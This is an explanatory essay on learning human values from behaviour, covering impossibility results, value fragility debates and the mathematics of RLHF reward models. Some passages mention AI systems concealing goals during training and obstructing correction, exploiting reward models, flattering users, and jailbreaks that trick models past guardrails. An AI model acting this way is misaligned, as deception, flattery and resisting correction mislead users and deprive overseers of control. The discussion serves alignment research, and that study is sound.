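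Each of these tests had only one unknown number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so a wrong model of the human had few ways to produce a strange reward function. Describing a person's values presumably takes many more numbers, and the experiments don't show how quickly the risk grows as numbers are added.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an observer who knows how a person is irrational can infer her preferences more accurately than if she were perfectly rational. In their example, someone must pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person would walk away whatever the rewards were, so an observer would learn nothing about them. An overoptimistic person would take the risk and head for the larger reward, which would reveal which one she preferred.

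### Learning the biases from data

A machine might avoid the danger of assuming the wrong bias by learning people's biases from their behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested this idea in 2019. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules it out without further assumptions, so they assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They then compared two additional assumptions, one that the person is close to optimal and the other that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

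Researchers simulated 12 kinds of people in 14 × 14 grids that each had rewards in seven squares. Six were a perfect planner, a naive procrastinator, a sophisticated procrastinator, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident planner and an underconfident planner. The other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers trained a neural network to produce the planner's policy from a map and a reward function. They could then work backwards through the network from a person's policy to her rewards.

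When they knew some of the rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and inferred the rewards for another 1,000. When they assumed the demonstrators were near-optimal, they first trained the network to imitate simulated perfect planners, then trained it further on 8,000 demonstrations while inferring the rewards. They scored each method by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards and calculating the percentage of the maximum true reward this earned.

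| Method | Average for all 12 | Perfect planner | Noisy version of perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned biases, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned biases, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learned biases, neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
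| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. Without either additional assumption, though, the inferred rewards were almost useless, as the impossibility result would suggest. Yet that version predicted behaviour best, so an engineer who chose between the methods by predictive accuracy would have picked it. In new grids it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 62% and 64% for the versions that had learned useful rewards.

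The network also introduced its own errors. An exact planning algorithm earned 98% when the person was a perfect planner, and at least 87% for every biased planner without noise, though it ignored their biases. It failed badly on some noisy planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

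By his interview with Filan, Shah had grown more sceptical of the project. He said that learning the biases had helped "only a little bit", and that he had expected knowing some of the rewards to help much more. He now thought the Boltzmann-rational model was a reasonable choice, since it gives every action some probability and gives better actions a higher probability. He was not at all convinced that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. He expected a helpful system to learn what people want mostly by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with them, and only a little by watching them.

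He also admitted that he could not formally define planning "in the same way" in different environments. A planner could contain a separate rule for every environment and still count as one planner. In the experiments, he relied on neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions. Kokotajlo and Armstrong argued about this kind of preference for simplicity, but here the researchers combined it with further assumptions about the person.

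### Why the size of the error is hard to measure

More recent work has looked at people whose mistakes follow a known pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning a task. The learner's average loss relative to the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or the learner gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences in these settings, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Both kinds of learner eventually improve, so their preferences are easier to infer than those of someone who procrastinates all her life.

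Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner, so every reward function fits the observed behaviour. If the observer has an approximately correct planner, the error may be small when the person usually does what is best for her, the reward function has few unknown parameters, and the observer knows what options she had. When these conditions fail, the inferred values can be close to the opposite of the real ones.

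But an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which of these situations applies. In Skalse and Abate's framework, the wrong model fits the person's policy perfectly. Hong and colleagues could measure the error in their models because they had set the goals of the game. Shah and colleagues could do so because they had written the reward functions of their simulated planners. Outside such experiments, finding out how often people's choices are mistakes requires some independent knowledge of what they want.

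Filan suggested learning a little about people's mistakes by paying them in lottery tickets. Someone who wants to win and maximises expected utility should value two tickets exactly twice as much as one, so researchers would know her reward function and could study her mistakes. They would still have to assume that she makes the same mistakes when she chooses a career or looks after her health. Shah and colleagues made this kind of assumption even across similar grid worlds, and called it very strong.

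## The argument that small errors in values are costly

The harm from a small error about someone's values depends on what a machine does with those values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that a powerful enough machine could turn a small error into a nearly total loss. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.

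He claimed that losing any one of several human values would ruin the future even if a machine preserved all the others, though he did not think every error would be fatal.

### A universe without boredom

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (January 2009) named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most likely examples. He later described an AI that has every human value except boredom. It works out the most exciting possible experience, one that people would think well worth having once. It then takes the stars apart for raw materials and fills the universe with minds that have this experience over and over.

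Some readers objected that any intelligent agent needs something like boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new will miss better options. Yudkowsky answered that an ideal agent only needs to explore until it finds the best option, and can then repeat that option forever. Human boredom, by contrast, continues even after the best option has been found.

The example assumes a machine that controls everything, never changes its goals, and devotes every star to whatever scores highest. A film recommender with the same defect would suggest the same film every night until the viewer switched it off. *Value is Fragile* makes a claim about whatever ends up steering the future, which could be people, and does not predict that anyone will build such a machine.

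### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often conflate fragility with the claim that human values are complex. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* argues that if an AI had to do the right thing without observing humans any further after its programmers finished it, its preferences would need to contain a large amount of information, in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity. Arbital's *Complexity of value* adds that this goes beyond the claim that an intelligent machine could have any goal, even making paperclips. If good values took barely more information to specify than the goal of making diamonds, it might be fairly easy to build a nice machine even though nasty ones were possible.

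People also confuse both claims with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any values can fit any behaviour. None of the three implies either of the others:

- A landscape photograph contains millions of numbers, but it still looks like the same landscape if a few of them are slightly wrong. It is complex without being fragile.
- A phone number is short, but one wrong digit connects the caller to a stranger. Yudkowsky used this comparison to explain fragility. The number is also easy to identify, since anyone can look it up.
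- The cake-eater's rewards are just four numbers, yet her suppers cannot reveal them. They are not fragile either, since an assistant that valued her salad at 0.5 instead of 0.6 would order the same food.
- Complicated values can be identifiable under the right assumptions. Amin and Singh's experimenter could measure an optimal agent's rewards in any number of states, however irregular they were.

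The combined argument is that human values are too complex to write down, so a machine has to learn them from people. Behaviour alone doesn't show what those values are, so the machine has to rely on assumptions about people's mistakes, and some of those assumptions will be wrong. If values are also fragile and the machine optimises hard enough, the resulting error destroys most of what people care about.

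The last step, that small errors in values do serious harm, needs separate support because it doesn't follow from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The theorem allows enormous errors, such as reversing someone's values, but it doesn't show how much harm a small error would do.

### Leaving one thing out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of the fragility claim for a robot whose goal omits something people care about. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot is given a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and it raises this proxy as high as resources allow.

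The main theorem depends on whether, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either infeasible or has utility below u. If the condition holds, a low enough floor on any omitted attribute guarantees that the robot eventually drives utility down to u or below. This is true for any u and any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. If the condition fails, the robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this happening.

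Reducing an omitted attribute frees resources for an attribute that the proxy includes, which raises the proxy score. This is possible even in the state that scores highest among the feasible states worth at least u, so the highest scores overall must belong to states worth less than u.

Suppose an assistant manages the student's time, and she cares about progress on her paper (p) and her health (h). Her time and energy limit her to p + h ≤ 6, and her utility is

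U = 10 − 2^(2−p) − 2^(2−h),

so each extra point of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the theorem's condition. The assistant's goal mentions only progress.

| Progress (the proxy) | Health | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 7 | −1 | 2.0 |
| 8 | −2 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −4 | −54.0 |

At first the assistant helps her a great deal. Past the midpoint, each further point of progress harms her more than it helps, but the assistant keeps going because its score is still rising. Her final loss depends on how far her health can fall. If it could not fall below 0, she would end up no worse off than she began, and if it could fall to −4, she would end up at −54. An assistant that stopped when progress reached 5 would leave her at 7.9, better than where she started.

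The loss also depends on diminishing returns. If her utility were 2p + h, trading health for progress would always be worthwhile, and the assistant could keep improving her life forever while pursuing the same incomplete goal.

In this example the disaster comes from omitting health altogether. Suppose the assistant's goal included both attributes but mistakenly counted shortfalls in progress twice as heavily as shortfalls in health. It would choose 3.5 for progress and 2.5 for health, and even this large error in the weights would lower her utility only from 9 to 8.94.

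Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If none of them can be negative, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. This loss is serious but limited, because the theorem's unlimited loss requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

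Small errors in weights can still be disastrous in other settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a very good state only occasionally, but can stay in a slightly unpleasant state that is useful as a means. Suppose a woman dislikes working shifts (−1 a day) but needs one shift to pay for a trip worth 1,000, and each shift and trip are followed by 98 ordinary days worth 0. Her life averages about 10 a day. A machine's proxy mistakenly values a shift at 50, a twentieth of the value of the trip. Under the proxy, her current life averages 10.5 a day and working every day averages 50, so the machine would have her work shifts forever, at a true value of −1 a day. The proxy's only error is to treat a means as slightly valuable in itself; it omits nothing she values.

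### Ways to limit the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that several changes to their model prevent the disaster. These results assume that utility has diminishing returns and that the resource limit has a similarly well-behaved shape.

If the robot can keep every omitted attribute unchanged, people can give it a proxy that only increases when true utility does. But the robot may then be unable to improve anything. The student's time and energy are fully used from the start, so an assistant that had to keep her health at 6 could make no progress on her paper. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

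People could also change the proxy as the robot works. In the worst case this does not help, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of health for a tiny gain in progress before anyone could react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assumed an efficient robot, which sacrifices an attribute missing from its proxy only to improve one that is included. People should then include the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. At the start, an extra unit spent on progress is worth 64 times as much to the student as one spent on health, so progress is the right proxy. When both reach 3, an extra unit is worth the same on either, and she should stop the assistant. This procedure guarantees improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people review its goal.

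Combining the two approaches works even better. At each review, people tell the robot to trade off the attribute that matters most against the one that matters least, and to keep everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this leads to the best possible state.

These remedies require that people can tell how much each attribute currently matters to them, and that the robot does not stop them from changing its goal. Behaviour alone cannot show how much each attribute matters, so the remedies still face the identification problem.

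### Faces and nostrils

In 2019 Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned whether learned values would have the kinds of errors that make hand-written values dangerous. Someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a modern network trained on photographs will usually draw faces with nostrils. A network that learned human values might similarly get them somewhat wrong without leaving out boredom or consciousness. In the student's case, the assistant might misjudge how much her health matters without ignoring it.

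Nate Soares of MIRI was unimpressed by this kind of argument, and said it wouldn't interest him until the image a network rated as most face-like looked human. A network that generates faces produces images like those it was trained on, whereas an optimiser looks for the image with the highest score. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of a classifier as strongly as possible, they often get noise and strange patterns instead of a recognisable object.

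A defender of the analogy replied that it was meant to show only that learned models do not leave out important features, not that they stay accurate under this kind of search. A network may represent ordinary faces very well and still give its highest score to nonsense. Which fact matters more depends on how far a machine would search beyond ordinary cases. Researchers have measured how proxy scores and true quality diverge as they optimise harder against reward models.

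It is also unclear what makes an error small. Two descriptions of value might be close together in a network's representation but very different to a person. Rohin Shah pointed out that hand-written rules for vision and speech would be fragile in the same way, yet machine learning handles both. Another researcher answered that the networks' concepts predict images well but may not match human concepts, and that nobody knows how to check whether they do. The fact that smaller bridges of the same design had stayed up would not be enough reason to build the world's largest bridge. Shah said he was predicting what would happen and did not claim that anyone could guarantee it.

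Grace also argued that imperfect values need not be permanent. Corporations, political processes and most individuals already have aims that differ somewhat from everyone else's, and laws and social pressure partly correct them. If AI gained influence gradually, the outcome would depend on whether people could correct it faster than it gained power. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition on the robot's speed is similar. But this argument would not apply to a machine that behaved well in training while concealing other goals, because nothing would keep its real values close to human ones, and it would have a reason to obstruct correction.

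### Whether understanding values was the hard part

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic.

Barnett distinguished two tasks. One is to produce an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The other is to make a machine care about maximising that function. He thought MIRI had presented both as difficult, and that GPT-4 had brought the first within reach, since anyone could ask the model whether an outcome was good. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he stressed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to misunderstand those values.

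Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting anything in particular into a machine's preferences, and the complexity of values made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared better predictions of human judgements to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anyone could build one, but they are no reason to expect that anyone can.

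Barnett felt misrepresented because he had explicitly disclaimed the view Yudkowsky was attacking. He accepted another reader's summary of the disagreement. The older view was that human values are a small target that a machine is unlikely to hit by chance. Barnett answered that engineers can now point to the target with a very short program that queries GPT about what is good.

One commenter objected that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is also very short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system making it.

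A more technical objection was that a better understanding of human values helps only if it makes them easier to point to relative to the alternatives. Suppose it takes 60 bits to point to human values within everything a model has learned, and 40 bits to point to "whatever gets a high rating". If training favours simpler goals as a simplicity prior does, the second goal has an advantage of about a million to one. A model that has learned more might reduce the figures to 40 and 20 bits, but the advantage would be the same.

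### The older writing

The older texts support part of what each side said. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, explains that even if a system is intelligent enough to work out the intended goals, its designers must also make it pursue them. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in his reply, so it predates GPT-4.

But the same agenda calls writing out the operators' intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible", and proposes learning them from data. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom that floods a room while filling a cauldron. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. The broom pursues the goal it was given, so the fault is in the instructions.

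An earlier dispute is even closer to reward modelling. Bill Hibbard had proposed training a machine to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then using what it learned as the goal of a more powerful machine. Yudkowsky objected that the result could be a universe full of tiny molecular smiley faces. Here too the machine would pursue exactly the goal its designers gave it, but they would have given it the wrong goal.

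The disagreement between the two sides depends largely on when the machine comes to understand people. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that programmers would have to write a machine's goals before they fully understood human values, and that the machine would keep those goals even after it understood human values better than they did. His argument makes sense if machines learn to understand people only once they are already very powerful. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger later acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to become so good at language so early.

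Barnett was therefore right that an important obstacle had turned out to be smaller than MIRI's writing suggested, and Yudkowsky was right that he had always distinguished understanding values from caring about them. But GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions don't show what would happen if a powerful machine searched for the outcome GPT-4 rated highest, which was the worry about the smiley faces.

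### The argument since GPT-4

In the discussion under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky said that the rise of deep learning had made him much more pessimistic, because nobody can see how such systems work inside. He saw language models as a small reason for optimism, since engineers might find a way to make readable sentences an essential part of a machine's thinking. He would not want a superintelligence to follow a model's predictions of what people say about morality. He would rather give it goals such as having little impact on the world, but he thought these goals were missing from the training data because people do not have such values. Another commenter replied that people write about these goals, so a model can learn them.

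Vojta Kovařík, another participant, thought that language models already cared about people's preferences to some extent. He was more concerned with whether more powerful systems would do so robustly, including under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without relying on separate filters, make models that users could not trick into ignoring their guardrails. Unlike a model's answers to moral questions, this would at least be evidence about what the model does under pressure.

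A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* revived Paul Christiano's suggestion that training an AI resembles breeding animals. People carefully bred for friendliness would probably be friendly in the situations people face now, but might not be if their abilities far exceeded today's. On this view, training can instil values that are good enough for a long time, though it is unclear how long.

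Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts a version of fragility, in which only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value without a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes. It resists the pessimistic conclusion because a narrow range is a reason to expect failure only if nobody can aim for it well. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, for example, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers aimed to build them.

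Formal work on badly specified goals has continued alongside this debate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the problem to economists' work on designing incentives for someone whose actions are hard to observe, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also did.

Under Barnett's post, Stephen McAleese made the comment most relevant to reward modelling. Engineers build a reward model from a pre-trained language model, so it should start with everything the language model has learned about what people value. That makes it less likely than a list written by hand to omit something as basic as health or boredom. But human judgements still determine how the reward model turns this information into a score.

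## What reward modelling assumes about the people who give feedback

To train a reward model, engineers have to make an assumption about how raters' choices relate to their values. The usual one, stated in a single line of a paper, is that raters tend to choose the better answer and are more likely to disagree when two answers are close in quality. This assumption describes a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so their theorem applies to it.

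### The 2017 procedure and its use on language models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the score. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program's behaviour and marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers fitted a reward model to these judgements, and the program adjusted its policy to collect as much reward as possible, as predicted by the model. The comparisons, the fitting and the policy training all ran at the same time.

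Contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison. In the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. Results in the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons of their own, in less than an hour, without writing a reward function for it.

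People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so its rallies were extremely long and repetitive. The early comparisons had not covered the situations the program later reached.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the version for language models. Engineers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good answers that people have written. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reward model is often another language model whose final layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to raise

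average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy π from the starting policy π₀. τ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from π₀. Engineers include the penalty because a reward model is imperfect, and a language model that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

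This objective has an exact solution, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes as

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ).

The ideal trained model thus multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that rises exponentially with the answer's score. A small τ makes the factor very sensitive to differences in score.

### From choices to scores

The *Bradley-Terry model* gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

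P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

The probability of a whole set of independent labels is the product of the probabilities of each one. Engineers look for the scores that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the loss that they minimise,

loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other one.

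Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer A, and let d be the reward gap r_A − r_B. The average loss for this pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)), and its slope is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore smallest when σ(d) = p, or d = log(p/(1 − p)). If 73% of raters prefer A, the reward gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0.

Christiano and colleagues used a slightly different formula. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. Half of these random answers favour A, so the probability that a rater chooses A is p = 0.05 + 0.9σ(d). Engineers who use this formula infer a different gap d from the same labels.

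| Share of raters who prefer A | Gap with no random answers | Gap with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 95% | 2.94 | Infinite |

At 95% agreement, random answers account for every vote for B, so the formula implies that nobody paying attention would choose B, which would require an infinite gap between the two scores. In practice, the usual penalties on large network weights keep the scores finite, but engineers still cannot tell from the labels alone whether A is better by 2.94 or by far more.

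The labels also don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Adding a constant c(x) to the scores of all the answers to prompt x doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels in r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101. A reward model may give 5 to an answer about tax law and 3 to an answer about grief, but raters who only compared answers to the same prompt have provided no evidence that the tax answer is better.

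Rawat illustrates this with the decision to keep or replace an engine. Keeping it is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it is worth −0.5 in both cases. Rawat then works backwards from the ideal trained policy to a set of rewards. The inferred reward for keeping the engine is correctly higher than for replacing it, by 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But the inferred reward for keeping it is 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, so an engine with high mileage looks better than one with low mileage.

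The undetermined constant for each prompt does no harm if a model only answers the prompts it receives, since it adds the same amount to the reward of every possible answer. It could matter for a system that can influence which prompts come next, because such a system would have to compare situations as well as answers. In the 2017 experiments, raters compared clips that began in different situations, so only one constant was left undetermined for the whole task. Every episode also had the same length, which avoided the problem Knox and colleagues found when agents can end an episode early.

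### The rater as a planner

The Bradley-Terry model is Boltzmann rationality applied to two options, so it is a planner that turns scores into labels. It implies that the raters' most common choice is always the better answer, and that how often they err depends only on the gap in score. For the same gap, they would err as often when comparing poems as when comparing proofs.

Engineers can test part of this. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the odds should multiply, so about 88% should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, the formula is wrong. However, raters may pass this test and still share a bias.

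Suppose the raters' true scores are r, and some feature of an answer shifts their judgment of it by b. They prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ((r_A + b_A) − (r_B + b_B)). Unbiased raters whose true scores were r + b would prefer A with the same probability. More comparisons of this kind, or more raters with the same bias, cannot distinguish the two cases.

For example, imagine the student asks a chatbot whether her paper is ready to submit, and it isn't. One reply lists what she needs to fix, and the other calls the paper excellent. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the flattering reply.

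| Reading | True score: candid | True score: flattering | Bias towards flattery | Share preferring flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters value the flattering reply more | 1 | 2 | 0 | 73% |
| Flattery sways raters against their own values | 1 | 0 | 2 | 73% |

The reward model learns the same gap in both cases. If s is the learned score, we can choose any r and set b = s − r, and the result will fit the raters' labels. This is Theorem 1 with raters in place of the woman and her suppers. Few people would take the most extreme choices of r seriously, but both readings in the table are plausible, and they call for opposite training.

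Training can also make a moderate preference much stronger. Suppose the starting model gives each reply half the time. Under the formula, the ideal trained model will flatter the student 73% of the time if τ is 1, 88% if τ is 0.5, and more than 99.99% if τ is 0.1. Developers have found that trained models flatter their users.

Engineers can separate values from bias if they decide in advance which features should not count. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common problems: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer fluent answers even when the answers are wrong. It recommends comparisons that control for length to address the first, and fact-checking or expert raters to address the second. These remedies are sensible, but controlling for length treats length as a source of error, and the same text notes that one user may want the detail that another finds too wordy.

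*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) drops the assumption that every comparison is equally reliable. It adjusts the assumed level of rationality where there are signs of bias, and finds that this improves the learned rewards even when bias is detected imperfectly. The method relies on a language model to judge when people are mistaken, and the paper acknowledges that overriding explicit feedback this way risks paternalism.

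### What a reward model learns from raters who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one set of scores describes everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when this is false. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's income, the day of the week, or the instructions the rater received.

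In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American school students on applying to college. Most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for most students and much worse for the ones who need the money.

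The following version has three replies and invented utilities. High-income students make up 60% of the raters, and each rater always prefers the reply with the higher utility.

| Reply | Utility to high-income students | Utility to low-income students | Average utility | Average share who prefer it to another reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no mention of the grant | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| B: brief mention | 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 70% |
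| C: mostly about the grant | 0 | 9 | 3.6 | 20% |

The last column is the *Borda count*, named after a voting rule that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

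To see why, consider the slope of the loss with respect to one answer's score. It is zero when the predicted share of raters who prefer that answer, averaged over its rivals, equals the actual share. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted shares, so they must have higher actual shares too. (The theorem also includes a small penalty on large scores, which does not change the order.)

The reward model therefore puts B first, A second and C last. Majority voting would put A first, since 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. Ranking by average utility would put C ahead of A. The best-fitting scores place B about 0.3 above A, which predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

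The result also depends on which replies the engineers include. Without C, the reward model would rank A above B, even though nobody's opinion of A or B had changed. And raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. A would have the highest Borda count if all the high-income students claimed to prefer C to B.

The ranking matches average utility if the hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. The two may differ when an answer matters far more to some people than to others, as the grant does.

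A cleverer algorithm would not solve this, because comparisons do not show how much someone cares. If we divide the low-income students' utilities by 100, they make the same choices, but A now has the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank answers by average utility. They also warn that maximising average utility may favour whoever has the most extreme preferences.

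Real reward models differ from the ones in the theorem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible answers and changes as engineers collect data. A reward model with limited flexibility can do worse than a Borda count. Rawat describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues, which shows that reward models that add up a fixed set of features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. In Rawat's simulation of their example, this mistake became more common as the number of comparisons grew, until it happened every time.

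### Who decides what counts as better

Instructions can be a hidden context too. Anthropic released a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, while others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

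| Labels used for training | How often it scored the harmful reply higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both received no information about which question a rater had answered. The researchers also trained one that predicted a range of scores for each reply. When they judged replies by the bottom of this range, the first figure fell to 13.4%, while agreement about helpfulness was 66.2%. Using the bottom of the range makes sense if a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one, but it was the researchers who made that judgement.

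The instructions to raters in the 2017 experiments were only a sentence or two long, but they mattered a lot. Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which a simulated robot was "standing upright", and the robot learned much better from this feedback than from artificial labels based on the task's real reward. The raters were applying a goal the researchers had given them, so their choices revealed little about their own values. In such cases the instructions provide most of the normative assumption.

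The results also depend on which raters are included. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels do not express a preference, because people often answer questions without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Someone therefore has to decide whether an inconsistent rater is careless or finds the question hard.

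The same raters may choose differently under different conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could shift many raters' choices in the same direction, even if the raters never influence one another, and that a reward model could learn the shift. It presents this as a plausible effect that developers should test for.

Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that the same recorded choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding. Developers settle part of this ambiguity by assumption whenever they write instructions or select raters.

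### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the ideal trained model. Solving that formula for the score gives

r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + τ log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers to prompt x add up to 1. Because Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula just as c(x) did. The loss becomes

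−Σ log σ(τ log(π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)) − τ log(π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x))).

Engineers can minimise this loss directly on the raters' comparisons. Training raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the starting model and lowers the probability of the others.

DPO is simpler to run, but it makes the same assumption about raters because its loss still contains the Bradley-Terry formula. The student's chatbot would still learn to flatter her from the same labels. Some variants change the assumption. Rawat mentions one that replaces comparisons with ratings of single answers as desirable or undesirable, and interprets them using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Others treat training as a game between policies, which allows the raters' collective preferences to be circular. These methods assume different planners, but comparisons still cannot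 reveal a bias that all the raters share.

### Replacing the raters with a model

Developers can also have a language model do the labelling. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a short list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. AI-generated comparisons then replace human labels about harmlessness. Other researchers asked an existing language model which of two answers was better, and reported results on summaries and dialogue as good as those from human labels.

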